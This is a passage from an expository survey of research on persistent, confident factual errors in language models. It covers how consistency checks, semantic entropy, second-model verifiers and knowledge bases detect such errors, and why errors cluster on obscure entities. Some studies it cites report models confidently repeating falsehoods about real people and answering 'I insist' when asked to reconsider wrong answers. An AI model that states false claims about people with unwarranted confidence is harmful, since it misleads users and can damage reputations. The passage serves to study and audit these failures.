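The researchers followed the model Tülu 3 through its published stages of training to see when the confidence appears. The base version made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after training with automatically checked rewards.

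The researchers attribute much of the rise to a common training method called direct preference optimisation, which teaches the model to widen the gap in probability between a preferred answer and a rejected one, without limit. A model that lacks the relevant fact can still widen the gap by becoming more certain. When the researchers capped the gap in a Mistral model, it still made 1,559 confident errors after eight rounds of training, compared with 2,409 under the standard method.

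### Changing wording, instructions and settings together

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, varied more conditions at once. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI, then combined these with several instructions and five sampling settings. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions.

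The questions that a model first got wrong fell into three groups. If the model answered correctly under any condition, the error was a "semantic illusion". If it never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once, the error was labelled "expressed uncertainty". If it never answered correctly and never expressed uncertainty, the error was a "confabulation".

None of these is quite a persistent false claim. A model that gave 30 different founders for Corvane, all wrong and all without hesitation, would be confabulating in this sense, although its errors would be random. A model that named Whitcombe under 29 paraphrases and Oduya under the last would have a semantic illusion. For the median question in that group, Gemma answered correctly under only 17 per cent of paraphrases and Llama under 13 per cent. A false claim that appears in most of a model's answers can still harm the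 person it describes, even if the other answers are correct.

When all the instructions demanded an answer, 36 per cent of the errors were confabulations and 2 per cent were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, while semantic illusions barely changed. Many falsehoods that the model repeats under every paraphrase may therefore depend on the demand for an answer. The fall in confabulations probably overstates the effect, because a question leaves the confabulation group if the model expresses uncertainty even once, in any condition.

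A tester asking about Corvane should include at least one prompt that lets the model decline to answer. If the model still names Whitcombe, the claim is more firmly established than one that appears only after "Reply with a name and nothing else".

Kim and colleagues also found that labels from about ten paraphrases agreed closely with those from the full set of 30. Ten is therefore a reasonable starting point, although a new paraphrase can always reveal a right answer that all 30 missed. Llama's answers also support grouping by meaning, because across sampling settings the exact text matched only 34 per cent of the time, while the labels agreed 85 per cent of the time.

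### Certainty as a substitute for repetition

Asking every question dozens of times takes a lot of compute, so a measure of the model's certainty would be useful if it could identify persistent errors. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a "delusion" as a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in correct answers. They measured confidence in several ways, including token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples, and the model's stated confidence.

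The results depend heavily on how confidence is measured. Among the same wrong answers from one Mistral model on TriviaQA, 17 per cent counted as delusions when the researchers used agreement between samples, and about 92 per cent did when they asked the model to rate its confidence. The second figure is high mainly because the model gives nearly every answer a high rating.

Agreement between samples is the measure closest to persistence. By this measure, 20 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on TriviaQA were consistent enough to count as delusions, compared with 53 per cent for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which made fewer errors overall. Among Qwen models, the share rose less with size on the same questions and fell on another benchmark, so larger models do not always have a higher share of delusions.

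Xu and colleagues also found that delusions were harder to remove. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to say "I don't know" where it had been wrong, using equal numbers of refusals and correct answers. The model then declined 91 per cent of the questions that had produced ordinary errors, but only 73 per cent of those that had produced delusions. In another experiment, they trained a model on questions about fictional entities and mixed in false answers. Delusions increased faster when the false answers agreed than when they differed. If this holds for real entities, one falsehood copied across many web pages may do more lasting damage than many different mistakes.

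High certainty does not guarantee persistence, though. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors about facts that a model can state correctly. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one at temperature 0 and five at 0.5. They then put the same questions in two other settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Alice questions her less able classmate Bob, in a text with deliberate spelling mistakes.

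Some answers became wrong, and 10 to 40 per cent of these errors exceeded the researchers' threshold for certainty. The story about Bob may encourage mistakes because it says he only needs to pass the test. The child's request contains no such hint, but it also produced confident errors.

These errors are nearly the opposite of persistent false claims, because they disappear when someone asks the plain question. Even a probability of 0.95 does not show that an error will survive rewording. Simhi and colleagues call the errors consistent because the two settings often caused confident errors on the same questions. For one Mistral model, the overlap was 36 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for randomly chosen errors. But they did not check whether the wrong answers matched.

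Newer models' answers also depend on wording. *Hallucination-R1* trained a program to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to at least one of five paraphrases for 12 to 26 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly, depending on the benchmark and the version of the program. Ordinary rewordings would probably cause fewer errors. A similar program could test a false claim by searching for a paraphrase that makes the model stop naming Whitcombe.

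### Challenges, languages and new versions

To simulate a user who doubts an answer, Xu and colleagues showed models their earlier answers and asked them to reflect. The models could revise the answer or reply "I insist", and they gave the second reply more often for delusions than for other errors.

Huang and colleagues found that a similar request removed only 5 per cent of a Llama 3 model's confident errors, and the model also abandoned about 19 per cent of its confident correct answers. A Tülu model kept just 2 per cent of its correct answers, mostly switching to "I don't know". Whether a model changes its answer when questioned is therefore a poor sign of whether the answer was wrong.

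In both experiments the model reviewed its own answer, and no user supplied evidence or insisted on another name. Even when a user does correct a model, the correction applies only to that conversation. If Marta Oduya persuades a chatbot that she founded Corvane, it may still tell the next user that Whitcombe did.

All these experiments used questions in English, so they don't show whether a model makes the same false claim in other languages. Testing this would mean asking the same question in several languages and matching names across different scripts. Huang and colleagues already accepted translated names and native spellings listed in Wikidata, which would help with well-documented entities but not with a company that Wikidata omits. A false claim that appears in only one language other than English can still do serious harm where that language is spoken, and an audit in English would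 miss it.

New model versions raise a similar problem. The Tülu experiment counted confident errors at each stage of training but did not track whether a particular wrong answer persisted from one stage to the next. To do that, a tester would ask each version the same questions, with the same wordings and settings, and record what replaced each false claim. The replacement could be the right answer, a refusal or a different falsehood. If the tester checks only whether Whitcombe's name has disappeared, a new version that credits Corvane to another uninvolved person will look like a correction.

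## Why consistency checks miss persistent errors, and what a second model adds

A common way to look for errors in a model's answers is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. The answers should agree if the model was trained on plenty of text about the subject, and vary if it wasn't. This works well for random errors but badly for persistent false claims, which are by definition the errors on which a model's answers agree.

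### Two checks based on repetition

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is an early and influential version of this idea. In its example, a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability after the words "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", the model spreads the probability over many professions, so each new sample may name a different one.

In the main version of the check, the model writes a passage at temperature 0 and then 20 more about the same subject at temperature 1. For each sentence of the original passage, a language model then judges whether each of the 20 others supports it. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. A sentence that none of the other passages supports scores 1 and looks invented. The check needs only text, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

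Manakul and his colleagues tested a consistency check on 238 passages by GPT-3, most of them about people with Wikipedia articles. Annotators found something false in 73 per cent of the 1,908 sentences. On a measure of how well the check ranks false sentences ahead of true ones, it scored 93 out of 100, compared with 73 for random ordering. GPT-3 often wrote different things about these people each time, so inconsistency was a good sign that a sentence was false.

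Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the scatter more exactly. Their method draws several answers to one question and groups them by meaning. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. If the groups hold shares *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ of the answers,

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ).

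The shares can come from the model's own probabilities or, if the provider hides those, from counting the answers in each group. For ten counted answers, the entropy ranges from 0, when all ten mean the same thing, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning.

The two models that a tester asked about the founder of Corvane Instruments show what the formula rewards. One of them scattered its ten answers over seven names, with one name appearing three times, another twice and five once each. Its semantic entropy is

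−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.36 + 0.32 + 1.15 = 1.83.

The other model answered "Daniel Whitcombe" ten times, which makes a single group with a share of 1:

−(1 × ln 1) = 0.

Zero is the lowest possible score, so a program that flags high entropy would pass Whitcombe as safe. A model that correctly named Marta Oduya ten times would also score 0, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not the content of the answers. Drawing a hundred answers instead of ten wouldn't help.

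Farquhar and his co-authors tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that treats every difference in wording as a difference in meaning.

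The researchers also applied semantic entropy to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but no extensive biographies online. A program split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer those questions from scratch. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The researchers say the method targets arbitrary errors and does not cover consistent errors learned from training data.

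Mistakes in grouping answers by meaning can also hide persistent errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and to "1 October 1998" in two others. The program put these in separate groups, so a consistent answer looked uncertain. An auditor who groups answers this strictly could record a persistent false claim as a random error.

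### How far detection falls

Tan and colleagues measured how much worse detectors perform on self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same in all sixteen samples. They first counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on school science questions and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

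The researchers then built two test sets for each of four models. Both sets included correct answers, but the errors were all self-consistent in one and all inconsistent in the other, in equal numbers. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and both collections of questions.

| What the detector uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
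| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "true" when the model checks its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier plus a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from how the researchers chose the errors. They selected questions on which sixteen answers agreed, so another ten answers at the same temperature were unlikely to disagree much. They didn't select the correct answers that way, and some of those varied a little. This made correct answers look slightly more suspect than wrong ones, which explains how a detector can do worse than guessing.

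The losses in the other rows are more informative, because those detectors don't count agreement. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) supports this reading. It separated repeated from varying wrong answers in 12 combinations of models and question sets, including PopQA, and found that repeated errors were still harder to detect on two measures chosen to avoid the circularity. Whether a question produced a repeated or a varying error also depended on the model.

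How well a consistency check works in ordinary use depends on how many of the errors are persistent. On TruthfulQA, where many are, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy. Huang and colleagues report 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for the assistants built from them, while Farquhar's team found 0.79 for assistants. The mix of errors may explain the gap between the two results for assistants, since Huang's team give their figures in a discussion of highly confident errors, though they don't specify which answers they scored.

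On hard questions, a model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong about half the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 people on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. For about three-quarters of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same option in at least 80 per cent of its answers. That option was wrong 48 per cent of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and about as accurate.

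Some of this agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the orders for only 56 per cent of them. A free-text question about Corvane has no option letters, so this source of false agreement would disappear.

### Reading a second model's internal state

The best detectors in the table use a model's *internal state*, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. To build one, Tan's team ran questions and answers through a model, recorded the numbers at the last token, and trained a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier worked less well on self-consistent errors, which suggests that a model's internal state often looks similar whether the answer it repeats is right or wrong.

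Their remedy adds a second model, called the verifier. It doesn't answer the question. It processes the question together with the original model's answer, and another small classifier reads its internal state. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the verifier.

The researchers chose λ by trying 21 values on separate questions. On self-consistent errors, the verifier raised the AUROC by about 0.06 on average when they trained and tested the classifiers on the same collection of questions. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, the AUROC without the verifier was lower, and the verifier raised it by about 0.08.

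Much of the gain seems to come from using a more capable model as the verifier. For errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier without a verifier reached 0.825 on the science questions. Verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 and 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the combined detector did not use the original model and still reached 0.869.

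That last result is useful to anyone auditing a commercial product, because the original model's internal state is normally secret. A verifier needs only the text of the answer, so an open model can serve as the verifier. The auditor still needs answers already marked right or wrong to train the classifier. Tan and colleagues had these for trivia and science. A classifier trained on them may do worse on questions about the founders of small firms, about whom the verifier may have learned nothing.

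### Comparing the two models' answers

A simpler approach is to ask several models the question and compare their answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by how much it differs in meaning from other models' answers. Suppose two matching names score 0 and two different names score 1. Ten repetitions of "Whitcombe" then score 0 against each other, but 1 against the answers of other models that never name him.

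With five small models and the same total number of samples, comparing answers across models beat repeated sampling from one model on average in every set of tasks tested. The gain was greatest when the repeated answers agreed, which is when it is most needed. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that the answers of two large models flagged a small Qwen model's errors better than 100 of its own samples did, although Ali chose this comparison after seeing the data.

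Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. If one model always names Oduya and another always names Whitcombe, both get the same score, and an auditor who distrusts every disputed answer will distrust the correct one too. The method also fails when the models share an error, as Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge, so its value depends on how often errors are shared.

### How often models share an error

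Two published figures seem to conflict. Tan's team found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, and took this as evidence that such errors rarely overlap. But in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. They used 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match 33 per cent of the time.

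The percentages have different denominators. Tan's team started from every question on which one model repeats an error, including those that the other model answers correctly. Kim's team left out every question that either model answered correctly. An invented set of 100 questions, on all of which model A repeats a wrong answer, shows how the figures fit together:

- Model B answers 70 of them correctly and 30 wrongly.
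- On 18 of those 30, B's wrong answer matches A's. This is 60 per cent, the kind of figure that Kim's team report.
- On 10 of those 18, B also repeats the error in every sample. This is 10 per cent of the original 100, the kind of figure that Tan's team report.

So a second model can expose most of another model's persistent errors and still share many of the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both effects in one number. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. This share can be low because the models fail on different questions, or because they give different wrong answers to the same questions.

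The studies also differ in other ways. The 9.6 per cent comes from a single pair of models. The second was five times the size of the first and probably answered many of the questions correctly, so two models of similar ability might overlap more. Tan's questions also allowed free-text answers. Because a wrong answer could be almost anything, even a small overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. In multiple-choice tests, some matches may come from shared biases, such as favouring one letter. Ali found that a small Llama model answered "A" in 81 per cent of its replies.

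Such habits don't seem to explain all of the matching wrong answers. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 multiple-choice questions and calculated how often their wrong answers would match by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. When both models were wrong, their answers matched 50 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 27 to 38 per cent. Each comparison includes only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong, and some of the answer keys may be faulty.

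Models also share errors when they are free to invent names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined references to non-existent software in code that models wrote in the programming language Rust. Of the invented modules, 55 per cent appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25 per cent of other inventions. Models could also invent the same founder for an organisation, particularly if several developers trained on the same mistaken article.

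The choice of second model matters because some pairs of models share more errors than others. Kim's team found more matching errors between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models are less often wrong on the same question, but when they are, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer. *HalluScore* (2026) found a 62 per cent overlap between the questions Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet failed, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35 per cent. The study measured how often models failed the same questions, not whether they gave the same wrong answers.

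Taking a vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the correct models were often outvoted.

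Shared errors also distort results when a judge model marks the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. A judge that also names Whitcombe as Corvane's founder would mark that claim correct. Judges from another company can still help. On PopQA's questions about entities, *DECK* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.77 for the best such judges, but no type of detector it tested was reliable when a model was systematically and confidently wrong.

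### Using the checks in an audit

To avoid showing guesses, a product can ask the same question repeatedly and hold back answers with high entropy. An auditor looking for persistent false claims such as Whitcombe should instead set those answers aside as probable random errors and investigate the rest. The auditor also has to vary the wording of the question, because of the prompt multiplicity that Ganesh and colleagues measured.

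Many stable answers will be true, and a second model can help decide which to check first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stable claims are false, and a detector flags 80 per cent of the false claims and 20 per cent of the true ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. It would flag 40 false claims and 190 true ones, so about one flagged claim in six would be false, compared with one in twenty on the whole list. This saves a lot of checking, but it would be reckless to publish the flagged claims as errors, because most of them would be true. The detector would also miss ten false claims, so an auditor should check a random sample of the unflagged ones.

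Deciding which claims are false takes evidence from outside the models, such as a reference work or an official record. Manakul and colleagues tested their consistency check, SelfCheckGPT, with such evidence by replacing the 20 sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The score for finding false sentences of any kind barely changed, because GPT-3's errors varied so much that comparing the samples already caught most of them. But on the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were partly true, the score rose from 53 to 65 out of 100.

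## Why errors gather on little-documented entities

If a founding deed is the only document that names Marta Oduya as founder of Corvane Instruments, her name may appear in a language model's training data once, or not at all. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that has only learned to imitate text must make errors at a certain rate on facts this rare. Their proof helps to explain why errors are common for little-documented entities. It doesn't explain why a model would name Daniel Whitcombe as the founder every time, so persistent false claims need a further explanation.

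### A floor under the error rate

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which don't follow from a rule as the sum of two numbers does. If someone's birthday wasn't in a model's training data, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two local councillors have one each. People who appear only once therefore account for 20 per cent of the statements. Under a statistical rule called the Good-Turing estimator, that is also the estimated chance that the next such statement would concern somebody new. A model that imitates the text closely will therefore give birthdays for people missing from its training data about 20 per cent of the time. Nearly all of those dates will be false, so the expected error rate is 0.2 ×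 364/365, or 19.9 per cent.

The councillors serve only as a gauge, because a model can memorise a birthday that appears once in its training data. The errors this argument describes concern people whose birthdays never appeared there.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For *N* training examples, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

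error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

*s* is the share of examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers and how often those answers occur in real text. Ten examples are far too few for the formula, because the third term alone exceeds 15. With a billion examples and *s* = 0.2, the second and third terms each subtract only about half a percentage point, so a well-calibrated model has a minimum error rate of about 19 per cent.

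The proof assumes that the training data contain no false statements, that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the data are false or the questions unfamiliar. The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. The first phase of training tends to make a model calibrated, but post-training can make it less so, so the floor on errors applies to base models and not necessarily to the assistants people use. A program that answers only from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated because it would decline far more often than the people who wrote the training text.

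Kalai and Vempala also note that their argument doesn't explain errors about facts that appear several times in training, such as the titles of published articles. Models have invented article titles, so rarity can't be the only cause of false statements.

### Why models guess instead of declining

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older benchmarks also give no credit for declining.

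Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 80 per cent the penalty is 4, and a model that is exactly 80 per cent sure gains nothing by answering, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied this penalty to products that answer from a store of documents, but didn't tell the products about it, to measure how they behave as sold.

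This argument about incentives is persuasive only to the extent that developers train on these benchmarks or use the scores to choose between versions of a model. It explains why a model would name some founder for Corvane, but not why it would always name Whitcombe.

### Why the same error comes back

Kalai and colleagues open their paper with an example of a random error. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

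In the proof's idealised setting, errors would tend to be random. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday should spread its answers over the year, so two samples would agree about once in 365 tries. If it gave the same wrong date every time, its confidence would far exceed its accuracy. In the example above, δ would rise to about 0.2 and the guaranteed floor would disappear. A persistent error therefore needs something that makes one wrong answer look likely or makes the model overconfident. Post-training is a plausible cause of overconfidence, since Huang and colleagues found that it multiplied confident errors at least tenfold.

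If many pages copy an error from one source, a model trained on them could become more likely to repeat it. Kalai and colleagues note that large collections of training text contain many factual errors and that base models reproduce them. The best evidence that repetition matters is an experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which false training answers did more damage when they agreed with each other. Post-training reduces some widespread misconceptions, but the people who run it are unlikely to know about obscure errors, such as a trade article that names the wrong founder of a tide gauge manufacturer.

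A better-known namesake can have the same effect. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, giving 1996 as the year of publication. The right answer was Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose later novel of the same title is much more famous. The year should have distinguished the two books, just as a profession should distinguish the two Anna Kellers.

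Some errors seem to come from a strong association. Sun and colleagues also asked where the computer scientist Josef Kittler took his doctorate. He took it at Cambridge, but GPT-4 answered Surrey, where he made his career. The false claims about Martin Bernklau and Brian Hood may have arisen in the same way, because each man was associated with crimes that other people committed.

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a mechanism that would produce such errors. Training adjusts the weights a little for each piece of text, so common patterns are reinforced many times, while a rare fact gets only a few adjustments, which later ones may overwrite. The model can then reduce its average error by predicting whatever usually comes next. GPT-4 seems to have done this when it described Tj Singh as an actor, when he worked on the visual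 effects of the film *John Carter*.

The software that draws the tokens can add to the effect because, as Badhe and colleagues point out, it often discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Suppose each name is a single token, the model gives Whitcombe 92 per cent and Oduya 3 per cent, and the software keeps only the most likely names that together reach 90 per cent. It would then keep only Whitcombe, and a tester would see him in every sample, although sampling from the model's full probabilities would produce another name eight times in a hundred.

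All this evidence is indirect. Each answer about *Choke*, Kittler and Singh was generated only once, at the most deterministic setting, and nobody has published the training text behind them. A tester who suspects that a model has confused someone with a namesake can add a distinguishing detail to the question and see whether the error disappears. It is harder to test whether an error came from a false source, because the developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders search the training data.

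### What happens as entities become obscure

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun and colleagues tested 16 models on 18,171 questions about films, books, academics and general subjects. They ranked the entities by popularity, using measures such as the number of votes on the film site IMDb, and split each ranking into a head, a middle and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, the head contained 767 titles and the tail more than 7.5 million. The prompt allowed the models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence.

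| Entities | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | GPT-4 | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| Middle | GPT-4 | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| Tail | GPT-4 | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| Head | Llama 2 70B | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Middle | Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Tail | Llama 2 70B | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Both models gave fewer correct answers about obscure entities than about well-known ones, but only Llama 2 gave more false answers. GPT-4 gave fewer false answers because it declined to answer more often. When GPT-4 did answer, 46 per cent of its answers about obscure entities were wrong, compared with 37 per cent for well-known ones. For Llama 2, the figures were 86 and 65 per cent.

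GPT-4's results suggest another reason for false claims, which is that a model may recognise a name without having learned the facts. When GPT-4 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 39 per cent of the time for head entities and 20 per cent for tail entities, and otherwise declined to answer. A familiar name seems to have made it more likely to guess. Llama 2 showed no such pattern, with 36 per cent for head entities and 41 per cent for tail entities. Researchers can test the idea more directly by finding a signal of recognition in a model's internal state and altering it to see whether the model starts or stops guessing. Recognition would explain why a model answers at all, but the choice of Whitcombe would still depend on a false source, a namesake or an association.

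*COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models by asking the same multiple-choice question about a well-documented entity and a poorly documented one of the same type. Using the same question removed much of the risk that questions about obscure entities were simply harder. All the models tested did worse on the poorly documented entities. GPT-4o scored 93.9 per cent on the well-documented entities and 85.8 per cent on the others, while GPT-4o-mini scored 85.6 and 73.9 per cent. The study judged how well documented an entity was by its number of relationships in DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia, and didn't measure how often the entity appeared in the training data.

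In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 7,919 entities from real conversations with chatbots and found that 52 per cent had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each entity, then used a program to split the paragraphs into single claims and check them against web pages. Of the five largest categories of entity, people had the lowest share of supported claims for 13 of the 15 models.

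Zhao and colleagues compared eight models' scores on entities with and without a Wikipedia page, and the models also did worse on those without one. The score counts a refusal as a failure, so part of the drop may come from models that sensibly declined to answer. A manual check found that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the claims marked unsupported weren't mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also removed ambiguous names and entities with no usable web page, which excludes most confusions between namesakes and the most obscure entities.

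### Current models

The models in those studies are old, and newer ones get many more facts right. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions that models answer without searching the web, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5 per cent correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1 per cent correctly. These scores don't show how many of the remaining questions each model answered falsely and how many it declined. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent.

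Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with "no penalty for being wrong". Refusals fell from an average of 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. This makes it easier to compare how much models can recall, but the new scores no longer show which models would decline to answer when they can't recall a fact.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that does separate the two. It covers subjects such as law, health and business. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The best score in the original paper was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the same version of the test.

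A harder version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), followed in October. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22 per cent of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its published rates imply that it answers about 59 per cent correctly and only about 5 per cent wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gives over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, despite its higher accuracy.

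The "hallucination rate" on the same page is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model *failed to answer correctly*. A model can therefore achieve a very low rate by declining almost every question, and a model with a higher rate can have a better net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points over its predecessor on AA-Omniscience while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

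Smaller models also differ in how willing they are to decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8 per cent of the entities correctly, but Llama described 30 per cent wrongly and Gemma 59 per cent.

None of these figures is an error rate for small firms or private individuals. The questions in *SimpleQA Verified* derive from a set that people chose to be difficult for GPT-4. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions that interest many users and have answers supported by Wikipedia, so a company like Corvane could not appear in it. The scores also don't show how many of the wrong answers would recur.

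### Where to look

Whether auditors should search among famous or obscure entities depends on what they want to count. On the film questions in *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4 was wrong almost equally often about the most popular films, the head (14.8 per cent), and the least popular, the tail (14.7 per cent). If users asked about films in proportion to their votes on IMDb, the 767 titles in the head would attract as many questions as the 7.5 million in the tail, and would produce about as many wrong answers. An auditor who wants to reduce the number of false statements that people read should therefore start with those 767 titles, while one who wants to count the films a model misdescribes would find nearly all of them in the tail.

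Votes only roughly indicate what people ask a chatbot, and neither count measures the harm one false answer can do. A false claim about a local contractor may reach very few readers, but some of them, like the customers of Wolf River Electric, may be deciding whether to cancel a contract.

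## Searching for errors with a knowledge base

An auditor who has chosen which entities to test needs questions with known answers, and a knowledge base can supply thousands of them. If Wikidata had an entry for Corvane Instruments, a program could take the triple (Corvane Instruments, founded by, Marta Oduya), hide the last part, and ask a model who founded the company. It would then compare the answer with "Marta Oduya" and record a match or a contradiction. Nobody has to write the questions or mark the answers by hand, but each step can produce contradictions that aren't caused by a model error.

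### Where false alarms come from

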